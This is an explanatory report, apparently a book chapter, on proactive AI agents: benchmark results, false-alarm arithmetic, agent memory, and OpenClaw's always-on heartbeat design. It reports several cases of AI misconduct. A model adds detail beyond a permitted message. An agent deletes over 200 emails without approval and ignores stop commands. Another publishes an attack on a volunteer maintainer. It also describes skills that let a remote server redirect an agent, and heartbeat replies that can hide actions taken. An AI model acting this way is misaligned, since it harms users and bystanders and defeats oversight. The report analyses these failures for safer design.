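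Silence alone was not enough, as a small Qwen model held back in 21% of cases and still reached only 41.5%. Looking things up first also helped. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the agent had read a relevant record or file, and 41% when it had not. Part of this gap reflects differences between models and situations, but about 9 points remained after Pei and colleagues adjusted for them.

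Even when the timing was right, agents misjudged how much to do. Rejected reminders often contained too little to be useful, while rejected actions usually exceeded what the user had allowed. In one scenario, a file permitted the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent only those words. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

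Human judges make HALO more convincing than a benchmark scored entirely by software, but they were judging help for fictional people. Only one annotator judged each response, so the rate of disagreement between annotators is unknown. The annotators also had similar backgrounds. Before the test, two reviewers checked the scenarios and disagreed on whether to approve 165 of the 400, which suggests that such questions often have no obvious answer.

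### How rare needs multiply false alarms

Benchmarks contain far more occasions for help than ordinary life does. In HALO, annotators accepted half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 800 responses as good interventions, so there was a useful way to help in at least half the moments. Pei and colleagues warn that they did not design their scenarios to reflect how often people need such help in everyday life.

Suppose an agent checks a hotel manager's email, calendar and bookings every ten minutes. After about 21 eight-hour working days it has made 1,000 checks, and the manager needed help at 20 of them. The agent offers help at 18 of those 20 (90%) and misses the other two. It also offers unneeded help at 49 of the other 980 checks (5%). The manager therefore receives 67 messages, of which only 18 (27%) are useful.

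The share of interventions that are useful is called precision. If *r* is the share of moments that call for help, *s* the share of those that the agent catches and *f* the share of other moments at which it speaks, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The same agent looks very different on a benchmark full of needs.

| Moments that call for help, out of 1,000 | Useful interventions | Unwanted interventions | Precision |
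|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |

The same agent would have an F1 score of 92% in the first row and 41% in the third. A developer who tests an agent on a balanced set of examples could therefore release it in good faith and then find that most of its messages bother people.

Detecting more needs would hardly solve this, because an agent that caught all 20 would still send the manager 49 unwanted messages. The agent has to be more selective. Useful and unwanted messages would be equally common if it spoke wrongly at 1.8% of the ordinary moments, and nine out of ten messages would be useful if it did so at only 0.2%. A more selective agent usually misses more needs. One that caught 70% of them and spoke wrongly at 1% of other moments would send 14 useful messages and about 10 unwanted ones.

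Whether that is an improvement depends on what the messages are worth, as in the expected-utility rule. The original agent does more good than harm if the benefit of one useful message exceeds the harm of about 2.7 unwanted ones (49 divided by 18). A warning that a flight lands after an important meeting starts could easily justify 49 glances at a phone, but a suggestion to tidy up a spreadsheet could not. This calculation also assumes that a message's effect doesn't depend on how many came before it. In practice, a manager who has dismissed ten poor suggestions may not read the eleventh, which could be the flight warning.

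### What acceptance and accuracy leave out

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The hotel's agent is right 949 times out of 1,000, or 94.9%. An agent that never speaks would be right 980 times, so it would score higher on accuracy without helping anybody.

Acceptance rate has a different weakness because it counts only the proposals an agent makes. An agent that offers one safe suggestion a month could score 100%. People may also accept a suggestion because it does no harm, such as a reminder about a meeting they were about to join. In PARE-Bench, the simulated user accepted 78% of Claude's proposals, but Claude achieved the goal in only 42% of runs. Real users can also misjudge proposals. One student in Pu and colleagues' study said the agent's code looked very convincing, which tempted some students to accept it and move on.

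The number of suggestions people open also doesn't establish whether they find the help useful. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, students with the persistent assistant opened 9.5 suggestions per task, compared with 6.4 for the basic version, but copied only 2.1 into their code, compared with 3.1. These differences could be due to chance. Most students disliked the persistent assistant, but a company that measured success by how often people open suggestions would have preferred it.

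Some researchers instead test whether an agent can predict recorded behaviour. Act2Intention starts from two months of phone logs, collected in 2024 from 90 users who also wrote down what they intended to do when they switched apps. Yan and colleagues used language models to expand these records into 72,511 intentions. One of the tasks is to predict a user's next intention from earlier ones.

A person's own statement is better evidence of intent than a researcher's guess. But an agent that correctly predicts someone is about to order their usual coffee may save them only a few taps. The most valuable help often concerns something the user forgot or never knew about, which a log of their actions can't contain. A log also can't show what the user might have done differently if an agent had spoken up.

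Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, similarly criticize accuracy, engagement and task completion as measures. They want researchers to study the cumulative effects of many interventions as well as the quality of each one. For example, a person might welcome every suggestion from an agent and still become less able to plan a week without it.

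Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* suggests giving agents credit for deliberate silence when scoring them. An proposes a benchmark that penalizes the agent for each interruption, and reports that its scores can distinguish between policies on 131.5 hours of labelled data. Both approaches would discourage agents from talking too much. But someone still has to decide which silences were right and how much to penalize an interruption, and those decisions need evidence from users.

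### The case for simulated users

The simplest argument for simulated users is that long or repeated tests are impractical with live ones. *π-Bench*, which runs over many sessions, argues that live users would make such tests expensive, hard to repeat and hard to scale. PARE-Bench required 4,004 runs for seven models. Researchers can't ask people to repeat the same scenario 28 times, and by the later runs the participants would know what to expect.

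Nathani and colleagues also argue that only interaction can show whether an assistant helps, because what a user does next depends on what the assistant does. Unlike a recording, a simulated user can reject a vague proposal, look for more information or change course. Simulation also lets researchers change one condition at a time. When Nathani and colleagues added irrelevant notifications, Claude's success rate held steady while those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 fell. Mistakes on a simulated phone, such as sending an embarrassing message, also don't affect real people.

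A simulated user is a limited test of interruptions because it can't be distracted. GPT-5-mini, which plays the user in PARE-Bench, doesn't get tired or lose its train of thought when a message arrives. It also takes turns with the assistant, so the assistant can never interrupt it mid-sentence. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out fatigue, mood, multitasking and differences in how much people trust an assistant. They told the simulated user to be strict about accepting proposals, and a more trusting one would presumably have accepted more of them.

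Their runs also end after ten turns. When Claude made a proposal, the simulated user gathered more information 18% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases the run ended before the user had decided. A real person might have accepted the proposal later or forgotten about it.

Nathani and colleagues found that the ranking of assistants stayed the same when they changed the model that played the user. This makes simulated users useful for choosing between assistants and discarding poor ones before people have to use them. It doesn't establish that an acceptance rate of 78% would hold for real people, because every model that plays a user may be more patient than a busy person.

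### What longer randomized trials would add

Chen and colleagues randomized their experiment, but a 40-minute session with tasks the researchers chose can't show whether people keep reading suggestions after a month. Kuo and colleagues studied real work but had no comparison group. A stronger trial would give a proactive agent to a random half of, say, 200 hotel managers for three months. The others would get the same model with the same access to their data, but it would respond only when asked. Unlike Chen and colleagues' comparison, this would separate the effect of the agent's initiative from the effect of its access to information.

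The researchers could then compare outcomes outside the software, such as lost bookings, hours worked and mistakes that guests noticed. They could also ask each group to work without the agent for a few days at the end, to see whether people had come to depend on it. The analysis would have to include everyone who started, even those who switched the agent off in the first week.

Researchers could also randomize individual messages, as developers of health apps do. Software would withhold a random half of the messages from the hotel's agent, except urgent warnings. In a month with 18 useful messages per manager, only about nine would be sent and nine withheld, so the trial would need many managers to detect an effect. This method also can't measure the harm that one message does to the next. If a poor suggestion in the morning makes a manager ignore a good one in the afternoon, the good one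 will look useless. Randomizing by manager instead of by message avoids this problem.

Missed needs are harder to count under either design. In the example, the agent stays silent at 933 moments and is wrong at two of them. A reviewer who checked silent moments at random would have to examine about 470 on average for each mistake found. The reviewer would also need access to the manager's email and calendar, and probably her help, since an outsider may not recognize what she would have wanted to know.

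A model may also be replaced before a three-month trial of it ends. Pu and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4 and Chen and colleagues' on GPT-4o, and newer models have long since replaced both. Trials are therefore likely to be most useful for design questions that will still matter after a particular model is replaced, such as whether to interrupt at the end of a task, how many messages a day people tolerate and whether they should be able to see what the agent is doing.

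## Idle-time computation: what an agent remembers and prepares between requests

When a hotel manager asks an agent to move Tuesday's call with a tour operator, the agent knows from the request what she wants and that she wants it now. An agent that starts work without a request has to infer both, so it needs to know what she is doing, what she has committed to, what she prefers, and what it has already told her or done for her. For example, an agent that checks her calendar every ten minutes but keeps no record of its own messages would warn her about the same clash each time.

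The agent can get some of this by reading her accounts when it starts. The rest has to come from long-term memory, which is whatever the harness keeps after a run ends. Between requests, the agent can also reorganize that memory or prepare for what she may ask next. Researchers call this idle-time or sleep-time computation.

### Screen, mail, calendar and past conversations

The following comparison is a judgement, because Tang and colleagues don't rank sources of information by how much they intrude on the user's privacy.

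| Source | Most useful for | What it misses | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Commitments with a time and place | Promises that nobody entered | Fairly low, though a title can reveal a medical appointment |
| Past conversations with the agent | Preferences, instructions, what the agent has already said | Anything that happened elsewhere | Moderate: the user chose to share this, but perhaps for another purpose |
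| Mail | Requests, promises and changes of plan | Matters the user settled by phone | High: it includes the words of people who never dealt with the agent |
| Screen | Current activity, and whether this is a bad moment | The reasons behind the activity | Highest: it can show passwords, private messages and everything else |

A calendar entry gives a commitment and its time, so an agent learns a lot from a little text. Most moments in a screen recording contain no occasion for help, but only the screen shows that the manager is halfway through a difficult contract. An agent that needs to know this could record that she is busy and discard the image. It makes sense to start with the calendar and past conversations, add mail for tasks that depend on it, and add the screen last. Mail is also a security risk because any stranger can put text in the inbox.

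### Files, extracted facts and summaries

The simplest long-term memory is a plain text file, such as a coding agent's instruction file, that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of each run. The manager can open it to check and correct what the agent will know. But the whole file takes up room in the context window, even if the run needs only one line.

Extracted facts take up less room. After a conversation, a model picks out statements worth keeping, and the harness stores each one in a database, ideally with its date and source. When a run starts, software searches for statements related to the task and puts only those into the prompt. If the search misses a fact, the agent works without it.

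A summary is a short account of many conversations, written by a model. Like compaction, summarizing loses detail, but the summary is kept after the task ends. It gives the agent a general picture without a search, but the agent often can't trace a sentence back to the conversation it came from.

In *PrimeAgentOrchestrator*, Koch (2026) describes a system he used on his own computer for four months. It searches a database of 715 statements about 217 subjects and an index of his old Claude Code conversations, then writes the results to a briefing file that a new agent reads at startup. A judging model rated about 57% of the retrieved items as at least partly relevant. Briefings averaged 11.5 items, so a new agent typically started with about five that were irrelevant to its task.

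Koch also gave five tasks to agents with and without a briefing. The briefed agents averaged 9.6 out of 15 and the unbriefed agents 7.2, but the unbriefed agents did better on two of the five tasks by exploring the computer's files. Five tasks are too few to establish an advantage, as Koch acknowledges.

### A preference that changes

Suppose the manager tells her agent in March to book calls in the morning. In June she says she now runs breakfast herself, so calls should move to the afternoon.

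With a plain file, the agent finds the line about calls and replaces it. With a database, the March conversation produced a record such as "prefers calls in the morning", with the date and a link to the conversation. In June the agent has to search for existing records about calls before it adds a new one. If it finds the March record, it can mark that record as valid until June and store the new preference beside it. If the search misses that record, the database holds two contradictory preferences. Koch's system doesn't resolve such conflicts and passes both statements to the new agent.

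When the tour operator proposes a call in July, the agent searches for the manager's preferences about calls. The search should return only the current record, unless she asks why the calls moved, in which case it should also return the old one. A summary is harder to keep current, because a model has to rewrite the passage and may keep an outdated phrase such as "likes to get calls done early".

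Deletion is harder still. If she asks the agent to forget that she runs breakfast, the harness has to remove the record, its entry in the search index and any sentence in a summary that relies on it. It also has to delete or mark the original conversation, because otherwise the next round of extraction may store the fact again. The harness can do this only if each memory has a record of its origin (its provenance).

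### Computing before the question arrives

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can usefully think about material before anyone asks about it. The study split math problems into a context and a question that comes later. In one problem, from a competition for school students, the context describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many starting stack sizes, up to 2,024 tokens, let the second player force a win.

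A model can work out from the context alone that the second player wins whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five. When the question arrives, it then only has to count the tokens. In the paper's notation, the model first turns the context *c* into an annotated context *c′*, and later uses *c′* and the question *q* to answer.

With this preparation, models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy. This figure excludes the tokens used for preparation, so it reflects the user's shorter wait, and total computation may well rise. More preparation also raised accuracy, by up to 13% on school problems and 18% on competition problems. But on the school problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without preparation when they could write at length after the question. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant notes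 distracted the models.

Preparation can also save money if people ask several questions about the same material. Lin and colleagues assume that a token costs ten times as much when somebody is waiting for it. If preparation takes *S* tokens, each answer then takes *b* tokens, and there are *n* questions, the average cost per question is

*S*/*n* + 10*b*,

compared with 10*B* for a model that spends *B* tokens on each question without preparing. Take *S* = 20,000, *B* = 1,000 and *b* = 200 as an illustration. One question costs 22,000 with preparation and 10,000 without. Preparation pays off from the third question, and with ten questions the average falls to 4,000. That is 2.5 times cheaper, which happens to match the saving that Lin and colleagues report for ten questions. If all tokens cost the same, however, preparation in this example pays off only after 25 questions.

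The benefit was largest when the context made the question easy to predict. A mathematical context leaves few sensible questions, compared with thousands for a hotel manager's inbox. In a more realistic test, a coding agent explored a project before learning which feature to build. With small budgets, an agent that had not explored the project needed up to about 1.5 times as many tokens after learning the feature, but with large budgets it did better than the prepared agent. The score measured only whether the agent changed the right files, not whether the feature worked.

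Letta (2025), a company that employs some of the researchers, released a type of agent based on this technique and expects it to help assistants take in large amounts of data in the background. Agents also have idle time during a task, while they wait for tools to finish. *IdleSpec* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of machine-learning work, tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the model spent reasoning, and that the model could plan during that time.

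### ProAct and the 200 scenarios of ProActEval

Lin and colleagues had their models prepare material that was already available. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAct, an agent that predicts what its user will need next and searches for it.

Suppose a user asks ProAct to schedule a project review for the next morning. After ProAct schedules it, a model predicts follow-up needs from the conversation and long-term memory, and drops those with confidence below 0.6. It rates each remaining need from 0 to 100 on relevance, how much information is missing, how much a search would add, and timeliness. ProAct searches only for needs that average at least 60. In the paper's example, slides for the review score 90 and a summary of risks scores 83, so ProAct prepares both. An agenda scores 54, mostly because memory already holds earlier agendas.

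ProAct then decides whether to send the result immediately, keep it for a later response or store it silently. It subtracts the estimated disruption from the estimated value, adds 50, and can notify the user if the total exceeds 40. This threshold seems too low because it allows a notification even when the disruption exceeds the value by almost 10 points. The agent should stay silent in that case under the expected-utility rule.

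To test ProAct, Hu and colleagues built ProActEval, which has five scenarios in each of 40 domains, such as tax filing and animal shelters. Each scenario has a sheet of invented facts and an ordered list of the user's information needs. For each need, the list records which facts answer it, whether it is essential, and whether an earlier need makes it predictable. In one scenario, a 23-year-old analyst asks whether her employer matches pension contributions, which makes it predictable that she will ask how to enrol. A model generated the facts and then the needs, software checked the links between them, and people reviewed every scenario.

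During a test, GPT-4o plays the user and asks about each need on the list in turn, skipping any the agent has already covered. A smaller model judges which facts the agent conveyed correctly.

| Average per scenario | No idle-time work | Idle-time search without prediction | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until the agent has covered all essential needs | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Questions the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
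| Share of claims without support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Searching without a prediction used many tokens and achieved almost nothing, so the improvement came from using predictions to direct the search. ProAct also used many tokens, about 105,000 extra for each question it saved the user.

Two other results make it less clear that anticipation produced the gain. In the pension scenario, ProAct finished in six turns instead of nine, but part of that saving came from its first response, which explained enrolment a turn before ProAct's predictor first runs. Hu and colleagues also adapted an older system, ProactiveAgent, which met only 32 of the 1,572 predictable needs in advance, compared with 703 for ProAct. Yet it averaged 7.15 turns, achieving about four-fifths of ProAct's improvement over the agent without idle-time work. ProactiveAgent saw the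 full fact sheet at every turn, which may have helped it give fuller answers.

Like other benchmarks with simulated users, ProActEval also favours agents that volunteer information, because a long response costs the user no attention.

### When the prediction is wrong

If ProAct prepares something nobody wants and stores it silently, the user pays only for the tokens. Wrong guesses do more harm when the agent brings them into the conversation. In a scenario about which museum objects to conserve first, the agent without idle-time work covered all 14 needs, while ProAct covered seven. ProAct had correctly anticipated 30% of the predictable needs, but the information it volunteered changed the course of the conversation, and several later needs were never addressed. Across the benchmark, ProAct was faster on average in 35 domains, no faster in two and slower in three.

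A larger search budget doesn't prevent this. When Hu and colleagues raised the budget from 4 to 16 on 50 scenarios, the share of predictable needs that ProAct met in advance rose from 25% to 43%, but the number of turns levelled off or fluctuated. The additional searches mostly covered less important needs.

### Does a proactive agent need long-term memory?

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test Tang and colleagues' claim that long-term memory is not a defining condition of proactivity. It compares the same models with and without memory systems on 233 coding and writing events from ProactiveBench. The paper's own system, Pro-Memory, keeps a list of unfinished goals. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

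| Model and memory | Proposals | Accepted proposals | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 24 | 8 | 17% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, search of past events | 124 | 68 | 61% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro-Memory | 171 | 104 | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 68 | 37 | 51% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, search of past events | 38 | 22 | 36% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Pro-Memory | 116 | 67 | 66% | 71% |

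The claim holds. Haiku made 37 acceptable proposals with no memory system at all, and did worse when it could search past events.

Memory mainly changed how often the agents made proposals. Sonnet made seven times as many with Pro-Memory as without memory, but only three more of its 233 decisions were right. The judging model accepted Sonnet's silence at 148 events without memory and its proposals at 104 events with Pro-Memory, so it must have accepted both silence and a proposal for at least 19 events. F1 counts a good proposal at such an event but not an equally acceptable silence, so memory looks more valuable when measured by F1 than by accuracy. Pro-Memory also received the judge's feedback after each stream of activity, which may explain part of its lead.

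Memory matters more when an agent has to carry out an intention at the right later moment, an ability psychologists call prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this over a simulated week with 81 tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Eleven updates cancel or change tasks during the week, and some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as email. The best F1 score was 65.1%, though the paper attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent in one place and to a setup averaged over models in another. Agents that simply kept a to-do list averaged 62.8% and raised few false alarms. Prompting agents every 30 minutes to consider checking their sources helped them notice updates but caused many false alarms.

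When Bei and colleagues ran this test, Sonnet completed 43% of the tasks on time without a memory system and 70% with Pro-Memory. But such reminders, like a timer, aren't proactive by Tang's definition, so memory helps most clearly with work that isn't proactive in that sense.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes memory one of the three main components of a proactive agent, with separate stores for the workspace, the user and global information. This is compatible with Tang's claim, since memory can be useful to a proactive agent without being part of the definition.

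### Stale, wrong and unwanted memories

A stale memory was once true but no longer is. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with a stored memory only by implication. Models that recognized a memory as outdated didn't always use the new information, and they often accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. Models had particular trouble when one change should have invalidated several memories. For example, if the hotel closes its restaurant, the agent should also stop planning around the manager's breakfast shift.

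Outdated commitments can cause unwanted actions. In one PM-Bench case, the user planned to call an insurer and later cancelled. Two memory systems retrieved the plan whenever something related came up and treated it as a reason to act, so they proposed the call too early, and one proposed it again after the cancellation. Over a simulated week, Haiku raised 46 false alarms without a memory system and 67 with MemoryOS.

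Pro-Memory reduced this to six. For each goal, it stores any condition, whether the goal recurs, and links to the messages that support it. Before acting, it rereads those messages and checks separately whether the current event meets the condition. It removes a one-time goal once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. When Bei and colleagues had Haiku reread recent messages instead of the linked ones, false alarms more than doubled.

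A memory can be wrong from the start if the agent stores a guest's nut allergy as the manager's, or records a guess as a fact. Lin and colleagues instructed their model to prefer new information and, if uncertain, to replace old facts with the most likely new ones, which makes the second mistake more likely. At the lowest budget, their instructions for answering questions also forbid the model to recompute anything already in memory. This saves tokens, but the model uses a bad guess in its answer without checking it.

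Other memories are accurate but unwanted. ProAct's memory labels each user message with one of seven emotions and an intensity, so that it can answer questions such as how the user felt at three o'clock yesterday. A manager who wanted help with bookings may not want anyone to keep that record. Kaur and colleagues also warn that a profile can build up from ordinary use without the user's knowledge. They call for memories that users can inspect, trace to a source and selectively suppress. Tang and colleagues would also give each memory a confidence level and a retention period.

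An agent can use idle time to clean up its memory as well as add to it. The system in *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) starts maintenance when more than 20 pages have accumulated, when searches become unreliable, or after a set time. An audit of 837 repairs found that none of the 59 merges had introduced an unsupported number or date. With so few merges, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. The check also can't show whether any of the 301 deletions removed something the user would later have needed.

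The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says current systems alternate between keeping everything and losing rare but vital facts. It suggests treating new memories as provisional until the system has verified them, removed duplicates and rated their importance. Rating importance is the difficult part, because a fact such as a regular guest's nut allergy may come up once in March and not matter again until Christmas dinner.

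## OpenClaw: an always-on agent run by its users

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. The programmer Peter Steinberger started the project, and it became popular in early 2026. By default, OpenClaw runs a check every half hour for anything that needs attention, and can then message its user, act or stay silent. Users choose the model, write the rules and pay for the tokens, so they also must deal with most problems.

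### The gateway, the files and the skills

The centre of the harness is the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the user's machine. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a single gateway handles every messaging channel, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. If the hotel manager installs OpenClaw on an office computer, she can use her phone to message the agent and ask for an invoice, and the agent can find the file and send it to her.

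Like a coding agent, OpenClaw reads its instructions from plain text files, but it has more of them. AGENTS.md contains operating rules, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md records the user's preferences. For long-term memory, the agent keeps a file of selected facts and a log for each day.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, notes that the agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating rules. If the manager says she doesn't want messages before nine, the agent can save that preference permanently. But a rule can also change without her noticing, and the agent may not follow even an unchanged rule. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code in March, notes that nothing enforces the boundaries in SOUL.md except the model's own reading of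 the file. OpenClaw could run commands in a sandbox, but only if the user turned it on.

Users can add abilities by installing skills. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes a skill as a script plus written instructions for the model on how to use it. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload one to ClawHub, the project's public library. The second most downloaded skill there lets the agent find and install other skills by itself.

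A skill can also change what the agent does unprompted. *Form Without Function* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's skill tells the agent to add an item to its list of regular checks. From then on, the agent fetches instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows them. Whoever runs that server can therefore change the agent's routine without asking the agent's owner.

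### One wake-up, from the timer to silence or action

OpenClaw calls the regular wake-up a heartbeat. In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation gave a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connect to Anthropic's models through a login or token. A file called HEARTBEAT.md lists what the agent should check. For example, the manager's file might list two tasks: look for urgent mail every 30 minutes, and look for meetings that need preparation every two hours.

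At 10:30 the timer goes off. Before calling the model, the gateway checks whether to skip the run. It does so if the time is outside any active hours the manager has set, the agent is busy, HEARTBEAT.md is empty or no task is due. The mail check is due now, but the gateway leaves out the calendar check because the agent did it at 9:30.

The gateway then sends the model a standard message in the place where the manager's own messages go. The message tells the agent to follow the checklist and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". This warning matters because a heartbeat runs by default in the manager's main conversation, so the prompt includes what she and the agent have said there. The model calls the mail tool, finds two newsletters and a receipt, and replies HEARTBEAT_OK. The gateway recognizes this code and discards the reply, so the manager sees nothing.

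At 11:00 the agent finds an email from a tour group that will arrive a day early. This time it writes a warning instead of the code. The gateway sends the warning to WhatsApp only if the manager has set heartbeat messages to go there. By default, it doesn't send them to any outside channel.

The agent could also act during the run, for example by using tool calls to move the group's booking, before the gateway checks the final reply. If that reply is HEARTBEAT_OK, the manager gets no message, even though the agent may have acted. The gateway also discards a reply that contains the code and up to 300 other characters, so it could discard a report that the agent has archived 40 old emails. The stored transcript may still contain that report, but the manager would have to look for it.

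The heartbeat makes the agent proactive in Tang and colleagues' sense, because the agent judges what is urgent and can stay silent. OpenClaw also has a scheduler for jobs at fixed times, such as a briefing at seven every morning. The scheduler runs in the gateway and stores its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. A scheduled job can run in a session separate from the user's conversation.

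### How the design differs from Claude Code's

Gu compared versions of the two harnesses from early 2026 and found that they solve similar problems for different purposes.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Programming | Personal assistance |
| Where the user talks to it | Terminal or code editor | Messaging apps |
| How it separates contexts | By user, project and session | By user, messaging contact and session |
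| Memory | Text files, with automatic extraction | Conversation history, with search by meaning |
| Source code | Closed | Open |

Claude Code can also start work on a schedule. Anthropic offers cloud tasks that run while the user's computer is off, desktop tasks that can use local files, and a command that repeats a check during a session. Claude Code and OpenClaw differ more in the environment where scheduled work runs. A Claude Code desktop task can work in its own worktree, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat usually works on live accounts.

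### Forty-eight decisions a day

An agent that wakes every 30 minutes wakes 48 times a day. If it wrongly acts on 1% of those wake-ups and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong action is about 38% in a day (1 − 0.99^48) and 97% in a week.

| Schedule | Wake-ups a day | Days with a wrong action, at a 1% error rate | Days with a wrong action, at 0.1% | Wrong actions a year, at 1% |
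|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, all day | 48 | 38% | 4.7% | 175 |
| Every 30 minutes, 09:00 to 22:00 | 26 | 23% | 2.6% | 95 |
| Every hour, all day | 24 | 21% | 2.4% | 88 |

An agent that wakes up every 30 minutes must err only once in about 17,500 wake-ups to average one wrong action a year. A 99% success rate is poor for a decision the agent makes 48 times a day, even if it sounds good for a task the manager requests twice a week.

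Real errors are probably not independent. If a confusing email stays in the inbox, the agent may make the same mistake at the next wake-up. If mistakes came in runs of six, the agent would still average about one wrong action every two days, but they would fall on fewer than one day in ten. That might be better for the manager if she notices the first mistake, and worse if all six happen overnight.

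Longer intervals may help less than they appear to in the table. An agent that wakes up every hour has twice as much new mail to judge each time as one that wakes up every half hour, so its error rate per wake-up may rise. Restricting what the agent may do works more reliably. If it can only send the manager a message, a wrong action just makes her glance at her phone unnecessarily.

### What the heartbeat costs

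According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens when it includes a full conversation history. At that rate, 48 heartbeats a day would use 4.8 million tokens, or 144 million in a 30-day month. If the model's provider charged $1 per million tokens, the manager would pay $144 a month, even if the agent never found anything. The bill may be lower if the discount for recently processed text still applies half an hour later, at the next heartbeat.

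*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) attributes the high token use to OpenClaw reloading its configuration files, memory and conversation at each heartbeat. Users can turn on isolated sessions, which start each heartbeat without the conversation. According to the documentation, each such run uses 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or 2.9 to 7.2 million a month. This lowers the monthly cost from $144 to between $3 and $7.

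The drawback of this saving is that an isolated run doesn't include the manager's recent conversation. If she told the agent at 10:50 that she had already called the tour group, the 11:00 heartbeat will still warn her unless the agent wrote her remark to a memory file. But isolation also keeps the agent's background reading out of her conversation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) criticizes OpenClaw's default for mixing background reading with the user's conversation.

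In the earlier example of an agent that sends 18 useful messages in 1,000 checks, full-history heartbeats would use about 5.6 million tokens per useful message. A warning about a tour group could easily be worth that, but a fixed program could notice most new bookings using almost no computation and call the model only when one arrives.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. She then connected her larger main inbox. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

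*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the loss to compaction. The large inbox filled the context window, and the harness dropped the instruction to wait for her approval when it shortened the text. The agent apparently still had the task of clearing the inbox.

Yue tried to use her phone to stop the agent, but it kept going. In her post of 23 February, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she says she had to run to her Mac mini, the computer the agent was on, "like I was defusing a bomb".

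The public account relies mainly on Yue's own posts, but the explanation fits how compaction works. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, Yue couldn't have learned from weeks of good results in the trial what the agent would do after losing her instruction.

OpenClaw has a safeguard against such losses. Shapira and colleagues report that the version they ran that month prompted the agent to save important information to its memory files before compaction. But the model decides what is important, and it can miss a crucial instruction. Yue could have put hers in AGENTS.md, which the harness reloads for every session, though the model might still have disregarded it. Allowing the agent to read mail but not delete it would have protected her inbox even if the instruction was lost or ignored.

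Her phone commands had a similar weakness. A request to stop is only more text for the model unless the gateway intercepts it and ends the run. An always-on agent needs a stop button that its user can reach from anywhere and that works regardless of what the model does.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement. Willison (2026) describes it as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the pull request because, as PC Gamer reports, the task was open only to human contributors. The account responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name. In the post, which 404 Media quotes, the account accused him of "gatekeeping"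 and claimed that he had rejected the code only because an AI agent wrote it.

Those events are public, and nobody seriously disputes them. Shambaugh also collected the account's GitHub activity and published it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in, and an apology followed before the 59 hours were over.

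The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, reproduced on The Shamblog, it was an OpenClaw agent that ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had it create its own scheduled jobs for checking GitHub and told it to blog often. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied requesting the post or reading it before it was published, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

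The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the line about standing down first appeared, so the agent may have written it.

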